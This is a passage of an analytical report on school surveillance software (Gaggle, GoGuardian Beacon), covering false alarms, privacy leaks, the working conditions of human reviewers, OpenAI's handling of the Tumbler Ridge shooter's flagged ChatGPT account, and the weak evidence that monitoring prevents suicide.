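Students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders, and one had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her. At least six had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender. Some screenshots showed role-play with AI chatbots. Claire Bryan, one of the two reporters, said in KNKX's *WA school districts monitoring thousands of students 24/7* (2025) that releasing the names violated federal student privacy law. The district apologised and kept using Gaggle.

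Gaggle then began requiring people to log in to a Gaggle account to open a screenshot more than 72 hours after the alert. The company said it had already been working on this feature but had not yet given it to every customer. For the first 72 hours, anyone with the link, including someone it was forwarded to, can still open the screenshot without logging in, because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and have to respond quickly. The change would probably have prevented the Vancouver exposure, since most of those screenshots were more than three days old.

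Like Vancouver, two other districts released too much while answering records requests. One, responding to an EFF request for data on GoGuardian, sent what appeared to be students' entire browsing histories, with email addresses it had not properly redacted. The other, Lawrence, disclosed student email addresses in 2026 when it finally answered a request from its own student journalists. Vancouver and the GoGuardian district leaked records of students' private activity that the monitoring software had created. Monitoring can cause this harm even if every alert is correct.

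### Flags on web pages

The largest release of flags concerns GoGuardian's "Flagged Activity", a feature that compares the text of every web page a student visits with a list of keywords. Maass, Barnett and Kelley analysed the feature in *GoGuardian*, a report that EFF published in October 2023. Flagged Activity mainly targets explicit material, and GoGuardian sells a separate product, Beacon, to detect suicide risk. The release is therefore mostly not about suicide monitoring, although people often cite it as evidence that such monitoring doesn't work.

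EFF sent records requests to 27 districts. Fewer than a third provided data in the first round, and two more agencies sent partial records. When EFF asked GoGuardian about odd keywords, the company said it had revised the list in late 2022, so EFF asked the districts for newer data. Three sent complete sets. EFF's staff then read tens of thousands of flagged web addresses and the keywords that had triggered the flags.

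Many of the flags were absurd. The software flagged the Texas driver's handbook because it mentions cocaine, and the book of Genesis because Adam and Eve are naked. It searches a page's code as well as the visible text, so it also flagged a National Archives page about the US Constitution because of book titles the student could not have seen. In Imperial, a California district of about 4,400 students, it flagged 9,387 page visits in six days, about two per student. More than 1,000 of these were searches for video games that the school's filter didn't block. EFF found no direct reference to suicide among them except the title of a rap song.

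GoGuardian concedes in its support guide that the feature can create "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise". The company told EFF that its revised list contains only terms tied to the federal law on web filtering, but EFF saw little improvement after the revision beyond fewer flags for foreign slang. In a 2021 letter to US senators, GoGuardian reported 44 million alerts in 2020 on 9.5 million monitored accounts and attributed about 10% of them to self-harm. That is about 4.4 million self-harm alerts, nearly one for every two accounts, and it is hard to believe that more than a small part of them involved a student in danger.

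EFF had only a couple of dozen Beacon alerts from Union County, Florida, and one from Alvord, Texas. Most of the Union County alerts came from searches that were plainly about suicide, such as how much of a medicine amounts to an overdose. There were mistakes too. One student had used a crossword solver to find a word for a Western necktie, and the site had suggested "noose". Another had looked up how to tie a noose and added "NOT SUICIDAL" to the search, evidently expecting the software to react. Beacon labelled every Union County case "active planning", its label for the most advanced stage, so the label did not help staff decide which student to see first.

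This tiny sample is moderately good news for Beacon, and EFF's report acknowledges that a filter for self-harm works better because the wording is so specific. EFF's shorter blog post suggests that Beacon may not be much more accurate than GoGuardian's other flags. Two dozen alerts are too few to support that, and those in the full report suggest that Beacon is more accurate.

EFF's analysis has other limits. EFF campaigns against this kind of software, its own staff decided which flags were harmless, and it didn't calculate what share of all flags were false. Some district files were incomplete because GoGuardian seemed unable to export more than 10,000 records at once. Even with these limits, some flags were clearly wrong, such as those on the driver's handbook. The data are good evidence that keyword lists produce enormous numbers of useless flags, as Lawrence's old system did, but weak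 evidence about classifiers that look for suicide risk.

### What happened after the alert

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. Her friends teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. One asked what she was doing on Thursday, and she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell without being allowed to speak to her parents. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, had a psychologist evaluate her and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

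Her mother blames the software for flagging words regardless of context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the software, since its purpose is to let schools step in before anyone needs the police. He said he wished the school had made the incident "a teachable moment". The school board argued in court that Tennessee law required officials to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious, ProPublica reported. The federal judge, Aleta Trauger, said this reading of the law "leads to absurdity" and allowed the family's suit to go ahead.

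Patterson is right that Gaggle didn't arrest anyone. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Where officials read the law as that board did, a child can be jailed over a false alarm about violence. A vendor that sends alerts there should set its threshold for violence accordingly. The whole chat was available, and a reviewer who read the lines above the message would have had good reason to doubt that it was a threat.

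Police can also become involved when the danger is to the student. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Officers said at public school board meetings that these had led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require these examinations when a person poses a danger to themselves or others.

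The Polk figure is hard to interpret because the officers' totals don't show how many of the 72 students were close to a suicide attempt, and the district did not comment. If most were, the software may have saved several lives. If doctors sent most of them home the same day, it put dozens of children through an experience that Sam Boyd of the Southern Poverty Law Center says very many remember as traumatic. Following up the 72 cases would do more to resolve this than counting another thousand alerts.

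The time of an alert also affects who responds to it. Evergreen once received an alert about a student who had written to another, "Tomorrow it will all be over". The district sent police to the family's home in the middle of the night, and the message turned out to be about a breakup. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) reports that outside school hours, GoGuardian's Beacon sends alerts to a different contact, who in some districts is a police officer. The adults who know the student best are then asleep or off duty, so people who have only the alert to go by decide what to do.

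School staff also describe alerts that helped them reach a student in time. Gaggle told the senators about a school official named Taylor, who received an alert about a girl at risk of suicide and hurried to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police to find her parents' phone number. They reached her mother, who found the girl about to take an overdose. Taylor was certain that the girl would otherwise have died. In Seguin, Texas, staff learned from an alert that a student was having suicidal thoughts, and the district's crisis team met the student and gave the parents resources. The superintendent said in The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) that this would not have been possible without Gaggle.

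The first account is much stronger because the mother arrived during an attempt she had known nothing about. Gaggle chose it for a letter defending its product, and one case can't show how often this happens, but dismissing it would be unreasonable. The Seguin case is more typical of what staff report. A student with suicidal thoughts got help, which is worth something in itself, but nobody can know whether the student would have made an attempt.

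Some students have used the software to ask for help. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking typed out what was happening to her because she knew a member of staff would read it. A student in Temple, Texas, wrote down concerns about a boy who was acting strangely, added every swear word they could think of to trigger the filter, and apologised for the language. Both cases count in favour of monitoring, although a well-publicised way to message a counsellor might have served these students equally well, since they knew about the software and wanted an adult to read their words.

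### What the counts leave out

These records include only cases that the software flagged, so they can't be used to calculate its sensitivity, the share of students in danger whom it flags. Measuring that would require reading a random sample of unflagged documents, as clinicians did with conversations from the chatbot Ash, or checking whether the software had flagged students who are known to have harmed themselves. Lawrence told Budington in September 2024 that it had no record of any audit of Gaggle's effectiveness. Owasso's officials say they believe the software has saved lives but don't track how well it works.

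In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. The district received 281 alerts for suicide and 168 for harassment that school year, but the totals don't show whether any of them concerned Benedict. An alert might not have helped much. Federal investigators found that the district had responded to some families' reports of sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference", and a district that neglects reports from parents may also neglect alerts from a vendor.

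The verdicts from Lawrence are uncertain too. An essay about wanting to die may be fiction, or the student may be writing about themselves, and an administrator with a queue of alerts has little time to find out which. A student called to the office has good reasons to say it was only a story. Some of the "non-issues" were therefore probably real problems, and some of the alerts that officials upheld may have been trivial. The published figures include no second opinion on the same alerts, so they don't show how often two officials would have agreed.

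Some officials hardly count false alarms as errors. In December 2023, Free State High School in Lawrence went into a brief lockdown after Gaggle detected threatening language in a student's email. Officials found no threat, and the district announced that the system had "worked as intended". A counsellor in Vancouver said that even a mistaken alert is a chance to get to know a student. That may well be true when the alert leads to a friendly chat with the counsellor, but if every alert counts as a success, the number of successes shows only how many alerts the software sends.

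A failure can also be counted as a correct alert. Student journalists in Lawrence investigated how the software handled different messages and found that when a student in crisis emailed a teacher and used the word "suicide", Gaggle intercepted the email and passed it to the administration. The teacher never received it, and nobody told the student. This would appear in the statistics as a correct alert, even though the software had blocked a message to the adult the student had chosen to confide in. One of the journalists said that administrators then told them to stop testing.

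Vendors object to being judged by their false alarms. Gary Margolis, who ran the social media monitoring company Social Sentinel, told Herold that any harm from false positives is small compared with the benefit of what the software catches. Officials from his company and from Gaggle told Education Week (2019) that many districts don't want to publish details of the shooting plots they have uncovered, and that growing demand from schools shows the products' value. A tool can be worth having even when most of its alerts are wrong, if the correct ones do enough good. But growing demand is poor evidence that they do, because schools buy the software out of fear of shootings and suicides, and they would be just as afraid if it didn't work.

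When Budington asked Lawrence for evidence that Gaggle works, the district forwarded the question to the company. Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to a survey of school staff instead. In that survey, users estimated that their monitoring software had helped prevent a median of one suicide per 200 enrolled students over two years. This can't be literally true, because at the general suicide rate of about 0.01% a year, 200 students would have 0.04 suicides in two years without any software, about 25 times fewer than the number reportedly prevented. The respondents were most likely counting every student with suicidal thoughts who got help.

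Gaggle's own totals of lives saved are open to the same doubt. According to EFF, the company claimed to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. An earlier total of 722 was a count of alarming messages, since Patterson told KQED that the company based it on how severe, specific and imminent each incident was.

It is also unclear how typical these districts are. Two-thirds of the districts that EFF approached gave it no usable data, and a district embarrassed by its records has more reason to refuse. Lawrence attracted attention because its students objected. The bias isn't all in one direction, since a publicist for Gaggle sent Herold to Grand Rapids as a success story, and most of the incidents there were still about profanity. Settings also differ a great deal. About 10% of Vancouver's students were the subject of an alert in one year, whereas Polk County's safety programme received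 about one alert a year for every 800 students. The Polk figure may leave out alerts that went only to schools, but even so, a false alarm rate from one district is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Newer data have been slow to arrive. The Budget (2026), a school newspaper in Lawrence, reports that its student journalists requested the district's contracts, configuration records and correspondence about its monitoring software in October 2025, and that the district quoted them a fee of $12,815 three months later. In April 2026 a federal judge already hearing a lawsuit over the monitoring ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law. The first documents, about 1,800 of them, arrived a day after the court's deadline. In July the judge ordered the district to pay $113,480 in legal fees and costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

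The students had not asked for new alert counts, and counts for Gaggle would no longer describe the software Lawrence uses. The district let its Gaggle contract lapse in the summer of 2025 and switched to a cheaper product, ManagedMethods, for $14,700 a year. Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the superintendent did not answer the outlet's question about how the two compare.

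## What human reviewers add and where they fail

Gaggle says its staff check every concern before notifying a district, yet officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts that reached them. The reviewers' working conditions may explain part of this.

### The people who read for Gaggle

Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former Gaggle moderators for *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, published by the education news site The 74. Most of the company's reviewers were contractors, as many as 600 at a time, and about two dozen were employees. Hundreds of the contractors earned $10 an hour on month-to-month contracts. None of the contractors Keierleber spoke to had worked in school safety, security or mental health. They got the job without an interview and trained with a slideshow and an online quiz. They felt pressure to get through 300 items an hour, or one every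 12 seconds.

Other sources support the figures for pay and speed. A Gaggle job advert in Rat Race Rebellion's *EXTRA CASH* lists a minimum of 275 items an hour for contractors, and BuzzFeed News' *Revealed* also puts the pay at about $10. The pace is high even for this kind of work. The University of Queensland (2025) reported that social media moderators in India routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or fewer than 190 an hour.

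Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people are not fast decision-makers and may not be right for the job. He also said contractors keep the price affordable for school districts, which have very limited budgets. A spokeswoman called the contractors "the very, very first pass" and said they hardly need training because they forward anything doubtful.

In a 2021 letter to US senators, Gaggle described a "highly trained content review team" that works in two stages. One reviewer reads the text around the flagged sentence and decides whether it might be a real concern. If so, a colleague studies the full context and decides how urgent it is. Gaggle did not mention that low-paid contractors did most of the initial reading. The description fits its employees better than the contractors. Blackwell (2020), an employee licensed to teach high school English, wrote in *The Human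 Side of Gaggle* that many teammates also came from education.

The quota is less absurd than an average of 12 seconds per item suggests. Conor Scott, who moderated for Gaggle while in college, said that 99% of what the algorithm flagged was harmless, such as pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. At 300 items an hour, a reviewer who clears 297 harmless items in six seconds each has about ten minutes for each of the other three. One moderator worked roughly like this and welcomed dull items because they left him more time for serious ones, but he still didn't have enough time for long chat logs in which students discussed sensitive things. The method also requires reviewers to recognise within six seconds which items need ten minutes, which is hardest to do with a long conversation between two unhappy teenagers.

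The contractors who do the initial review are the least trained people in the system, and their mistakes are also harder to correct when they dismiss something serious than when they pass on something harmless. An employee can still stop a harmless essay, but nothing in Gaggle's account of the process suggests that anyone looks again at a suicide note that a contractor has dismissed.

Reviewers' decisions may also affect the software. Gaggle told the senators that it trains its classifiers on about 45 million items that its safety team has labelled as concerning or not relevant, and tests them on another 25 million labelled items. If those labels include mistakes from hurried reviews, the classifiers learn to repeat them, and the tests count the repeated mistakes as correct.

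More training did not solve every problem. Molly McElligott, an employee on Gaggle's safety team for five months in 2021, had two weeks of training and said it left her and others more confused. When she raised a possibly inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult, someone at the company told her she was being overdramatic. She once found a student's suicide note, and said that being able to help made the day feel worth it. Several of the eight believed they had kept children safe. Former staff with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter, which makes their favourable comments more credible than their complaints. However, the company did not dispute the pay, the lack of interviews or the use of contractors.

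The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) reports that the students suing the Lawrence district allege that Gaggle outsources its reviews to third-party contractors. Gaggle had already acknowledged to Keierleber that it used contractors, and it still referred to "independent contractor projects" in its reply to a worker's Glassdoor review, *Okay* (2025). If the suit means that Gaggle handed the work to another company, none of this shows that it did.

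### Tumbler Ridge

Gaggle's reviewers let too much through. At OpenAI, reviewers worried about a user and the company told nobody.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. The company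 told the Associated Press in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) that it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but that the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

Van Rootselaar opened another account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the attack, once the shooter's name was public.

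On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI met with provincial officials the next day, in a meeting arranged before the shooting, and the province says the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter's chats. A day later, OpenAI asked for contact details for the RCMP, according to Seek Your Sounds. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports police confirmation that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack.

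Canadian ministers then summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. In a letter sent afterwards, on February 26, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated system's thresholds. The main change was to the criteria for a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI may contact the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting, but she did not mention any new review of accounts OpenAI had already banned.

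OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Reviewers read the flagged text together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk, or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The 2025 wording was almost the same, so the change is mostly in what counts as evidence of such a risk. Both versions concern harm to others, and OpenAI's August 2025 policy, quoted by Mother Jones (2026), ruled out police referrals for self-harm on privacy grounds.

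OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The first families sued the same month. One complaint alleges that the safety team urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). On September 2, thirty more people who had been at the school filed suits, which also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision and denied that public relations was a factor (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

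British Columbia filed its own suit in California that month, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected their reviewers' advice. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that no court had tested these allegations when the province announced the suit. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It also refused to give the province the chats. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Mother Jones then published what it said were the conversations, without disclosing its sources.

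The accounts differ on how widely staff supported calling the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the dozen wanted to, while the lawsuits say that the investigations team recommended it. If the staff disagreed, managers had to decide a hard question. If the investigators agreed and managers overruled them, OpenAI had reviewers who recognised the danger but had no power to act on it. A coroner's inquest may find out which happened. According to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), its scope includes the role of AI, the weapons, local mental health services and possible failures of state systems.

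### What the reviewers lacked

OpenAI's reviewers could read the chats but apparently knew little else about Van Rootselaar. Mother Jones reports that police went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and that they at one point took guns from the home and later returned them. (She used different guns in the attack.) She had also been hospitalized involuntarily, and had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on the gaming platform Roblox. The chats and these facts would have looked worse together than separately.

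Threat assessment teams, which include people trained in mental health and in policing, gather and combine information about a person from many sources before deciding how to intervene. Referring someone to such a team leads to more fact-finding, so a reviewer needs less certainty to do it than to ask for police to be sent to someone's home. A reviewer who treats every referral as a request for police will make too few referrals.

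Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, doubts that anyone can identify a credible threat from single statements. He argues in Kitson (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, that reviewers need to see patterns across several sessions, because current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a murder from a person planning one. OpenAI's reviewers now look at behaviour over time, which should help. But they see little or nothing of what people type on accounts that employers pay for, because companies buy those plans on the promise of privacy. One threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that there were half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, and that most concerned violence at corporate workplaces.

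More time would help Gaggle's contractors, but lack of time doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI, where about a dozen people discussed a single user. The reviewers' competence is harder to judge. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told Kitson that therapists have licences, training in assessing threats and strict legal duties, whereas AI companies lack both the expertise and the accountability. But one of the September complaints calls OpenAI's reviewers "trained threat-assessment professionals". If the complaint is right, hiring better reviewers would not have changed the outcome, because managers would still have made the final decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects in Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them.

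The imminence threshold also fit the case poorly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the company was literally right that the risk was not imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for sending officers to a house tonight, but a bad one for deciding whether to alert someone who can find out more, because a plan can take months to form.

A ban protects the service from misuse but does little for anyone the user might hurt, and this one may have made matters worse. It showed the user that OpenAI had noticed her. It also meant the company could no longer see what she typed, at least until she opened a new account, which nobody recognised as hers. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, though that is speculation about motive. Another source, with decades of experience in threat assessment, said that people often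 get around such bans and keep refining their ideas.

### Too many reports and too few

Gaggle reported too much and OpenAI too little, which fits their incentives. Districts pay Gaggle to warn them, and a missed suicide would be a disaster for the company, while school staff have to deal with the false alarms. Patterson told Keierleber that the algorithm errs on the side of caution because district leaders are so concerned about students. OpenAI would be reporting its own customers, and it says it avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing.

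The two companies' reports also go to different places. A school official who receives an alert can ask the student about it. In Lawrence, a student who had written "I wanted to kill" explained that she was emailing her grandmother about a fly. According to The Washington Post, 18 of the district's more than 1,200 flagged incidents went to the police. OpenAI had no counsellor to call, so the next step after a ban was referral to the RCMP. Because a police referral is so much more serious than a ban, a high threshold for it is easier to understand.

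Whether OpenAI should report every account as alarming as Van Rootselaar's depends on how many such accounts there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 2,000 of them a year and that two of the users later attack someone. Reporting them all would catch both attackers, but it would also report 1,998 people who would have hurt nobody. The public hears about the two attackers, but hears about the others only if a police visit goes badly wrong. OpenAI could count its own equivalent of the 2,000, which would help more in deciding where to set the threshold than any further detail about Van Rootselaar.

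We also don't know what the police would have done with a report. British Columbia says in its filing that one telephone call could have prevented the tragedy. That's possible, and a call would have taken little effort, but the police had dealt with her before without preventing the attack. According to Mother Jones, it is difficult to know whether a report would have changed the outcome.

OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because everyone who applies them to this case knows how it ended. A better test would mix old cases with known outcomes into a large batch of other banned accounts, hide the outcomes, and see which accounts reviewers refer. This would show how many harmless users the criteria catch, as well as how many dangerous ones.

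One case can still reveal a bad rule. OpenAI's old criteria evidently gave a lot of weight to whether the user had named a target, a means and a time, but someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot all three. OpenAI could have seen this flaw before anybody died, and it was right to drop the expectation.

### When reports multiply

*Alert fatigue*, the skimming that sets in after too many false alarms, can affect a vendor's reviewers as well as school counsellors. Megan Waskiewicz, who moderated for Gaggle for about a year, told Keierleber that she was "sort of half-assing it" and described the work as "click, click, click, click". This is the testimony of one tired and badly paid worker, and it doesn't show how many real cases she missed. A better classifier would reduce the problem even if it caught no additional students, because reviewers would have fewer false alarms to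 check.

*Defensive reporting* means passing on a case to avoid blame, regardless of how dangerous the reporter thinks it is. The rule for setting a reporting threshold is to weigh the harm to a wrongly reported user against the benefit of preventing an attack. A company that considers only its own interests will instead weigh the small cost of making a report against the cost of the lawsuits it would avoid. If a missed attack costs the company 10,000 times as much as a false report, it can expect to save money by reporting anyone with at least a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

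The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge push companies that way, although they may fail. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Kitson that under current law a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with a user that a therapist has with a patient, which makes it difficult to hold OpenAI liable for not alerting the police.

In *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026), David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argues that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them. He has a point, but punishing companies only for failing to report would encourage defensive reporting, much as Tennessee's mandatory reporting law did in the case of the 13-year-old whom police arrested over a joke. The single national threshold Eby proposes in Fortune (2026) could limit this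 if it also protected companies that applied it properly and decided not to report.

Fear of blame can also discourage reporting. A threat assessment leader in US law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often worry about a person, think about the consequences of a wrongful report, and then talk themselves out of making it. Before February 2026, this fear probably influenced chatbot companies more than the fear of being blamed for not reporting.

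Police and counsellors can handle only so many referrals. Suppose a police team can properly investigate 20 a week and receives 20, of which four are serious. It finds all four. If companies lower their thresholds and send 200, of which eight are serious, a team that investigates 20 at random will find fewer than one serious case a week on average. The police will then find a fifth as many serious cases as before, even though the companies reported twice as many. Sorting the referrals by urgency would help, but somebody would have to read all 200. The real effect may be much smaller. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 would hardly burden any police force if they went to many different ones.

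Police may handle a report badly even when they have enough time. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often failed to respond appropriately to reports. He still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm.

### Letting a stranger read

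A competent person can immediately tell an essay on *To Kill a Mockingbird* from a death threat, which Gaggle's algorithm routinely failed to do. A person can also explain a decision and answer for it. OpenAI lets users appeal bans and says it reviews those appeals. Human review provides this accountability only if the company records who decided what and lets somebody outside see the record. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the two sides still disagree about who made the decision.

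A drawback of human review is that a stranger reads some of the most private things a person has written. Waskiewicz reviewed flagged material, including sexual images of children, on her laptop in the bleachers while her own child played basketball. Gaggle told Keierleber that it could not prohibit contractors from working in public places, though it expected them not to. Its executives said that contractors see only snippets of text without identifying details, but former contractors described long chat logs, nude photographs and sometimes students' names. Patterson conceded that someone determined to save an image could do so, but knew of no data breach.

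The software searched for words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which Gaggle says it does to protect LGBTQ students from harassment. As a result, one contractor read the messages of children coming out to their friends, which he said felt like "tremendous power". He lost sleep over the explicit material and quit. His job came with no health insurance, while employees could attend group therapy twice a month. High turnover also leaves people who are new to the job reading students' messages.

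Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a 14-year-old in Minneapolis, wrote a class assignment about how music had helped him recover after a suicide attempt. Gaggle flagged it to a school counsellor. He and his mother had not known the software existed, and he called the alert a violation of his privacy. A careful reviewer could have read to the end, seen that the attempt was in the past and that he was doing better, and closed the case. One more stranger would have read his story, but his school would not have received a warning about him.

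OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These conditions are better than reviewing student material on a laptop at a basketball game, but ChatGPT users also tend to confide more.

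## Whether monitoring predicts or prevents harm

Even when an alert is accurate and a careful reviewer confirms it, the student is safer only if the school responds, the response helps, and the student was heading for harm that nobody else would have stopped. Few researchers have tried to measure any of this. O'Daffer and colleagues note how little research there is on whether the software works, although nine in ten secondary teachers in one survey said their schools used it.

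### Beacon and county suicide rates

The most favourable result comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, an April 2025 preprint (a paper posted before journal review). It compared youth suicide rates in 65 US counties that had sustained use of Beacon, GoGuardian's product for detecting suicide risk, to rates in 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

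Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in one group with the change in another, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out:

effect = (Beacon after − Beacon before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose both groups of counties start at 10 suicides a year per 100,000 young people. The rate then rises to 11 in the control counties and falls to 8.1 in the Beacon counties, 26.4% below the control rate. The Beacon rate fell by 1.9 and the control rate rose by 1, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2.9. This estimate is correct only if the Beacon rate would also have risen by 1 without the software, which nobody can observe. The groups' similar rates before the pandemic give that assumption some support, but the data begin in 2018, and two pre-pandemic years are too few to show that both groups were following the same trend.

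One reason to doubt the assumption is that districts chose to buy Beacon. A district that buys suicide-detection software and keeps it for years probably also has a steady budget and counsellors who can answer the alerts. Counting only sustained use makes this problem worse, because a district that dropped Beacon when money ran out no longer counts as a user. The groups started at similar levels, so there is less reason to worry about another common problem, that districts buy such products after a terrible year and would have returned to normal anyway.

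Many of the control counties probably had monitoring too, from Gaggle, Bark or another vendor, which could hide some of the benefit of monitoring in general. It also makes the 26% gap harder to attribute to Beacon, because Beacon would have to be far better than its competitors as well as better than no monitoring.

A county also has many more young people than Beacon monitors. Counties often contain several school districts, and official statistics on youth suicide often include people up to the age of 24, many of whom have left school. If Beacon covers a share *c* of the young people at risk and prevents a share *r* of suicides among them, the county's rate falls by *c* × *r*. If it covered half of them, it would have to prevent 53% of suicides in that half to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. If it covered a quarter, preventing every suicide in that quarter would lower the county's rate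 by only 25%.

Even with high coverage, Beacon would have to perform very well to reduce suicides substantially. If it covered 80% of students at risk, sent alerts about 60% of the covered students who would otherwise have died, and adults then saved half of the students flagged, suicides would fall by 24%. Even the 60% is optimistic, because the prediction algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed identified only about 45% of cases using medical records.

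Chance is a less likely explanation than the choice to buy the software. If the 65 counties had 20,000 young people each and an annual suicide rate of 10 per 100,000, the expected total over two years would be 260 suicides, and the actual total would fall within about 12% of that 19 times out of 20. Small counties could still distort the result if the average gave every county equal weight. In a county with 2,000 young people, one suicide in a year is a rate of 50 per 100,000.

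The pandemic is harder to rule out, because the gap appeared when counties differed most in how their schools operated. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* estimates the effect of in-person schooling on suicide using differences in when counties reopened their schools. Districts that taught online for longer had more reason to buy software that monitors laptops, so the Beacon counties may also have differed from the others in how long they taught online.

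GoGuardian also seems to have taken part in the research. In announcing the result, GoGuardian (2025) attributed it to "a recent study" by unnamed researchers, but a footnote to the announcement begins "We analyzed". A company is unlikely to publicise a study of its own product in which suicides rose, although it can do such research honestly and often nobody else has the data.

GoGuardian's wording became stronger over time. The preprint states that "causal inferences are limited". In its May announcement, the company said the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role in prevention. By September, it was listing the 26% figure as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

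An easy test of the result would be to look at suicides among middle-aged adults in the same counties. School software can't have prevented those, so if they also fell by a quarter relative to the control counties, something other than Beacon was responsible. Until somebody does this, the study is weak evidence that Beacon helps and very poor evidence that it prevents a quarter of youth suicides.

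### Counting students as saved

In the same September press release, GoGuardian said that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to the footnote, that is the number of at-risk students Beacon had alerted schools about up to July 2024. The claim is therefore true only if every alert was correct, each of those students would otherwise have been physically harmed, and every school's response worked.

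More modest assumptions give a much smaller number. If half the students were in real danger, one in ten of those would have been physically harmed without the alert, and the response prevented half of that harm, then Beacon protected about 470 students. These shares are invented, and the true figure could be much higher or lower, but protecting even 470 students would be a considerable achievement.

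The release also features Neosho, a Missouri school district that reported no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon alongside community programmes. GoGuardian says that Neosho's youth suicide rate was once 30 times the national average. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* puts the earlier average at two student suicides a year. Neosho has roughly 5,000 students, so that is about four times the general suicide rate of 0.01% a year. GoGuardian may have based its figure on a single bad year or a younger age group.

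If Neosho's underlying rate had stayed at two suicides a year, the chance of four years without one would have been about one in 3,000. So either something improved or the earlier years were an unusually bad run. At the general rate, a district of 5,000 students would average one suicide every two years and would go four years without any about 14% of the time.

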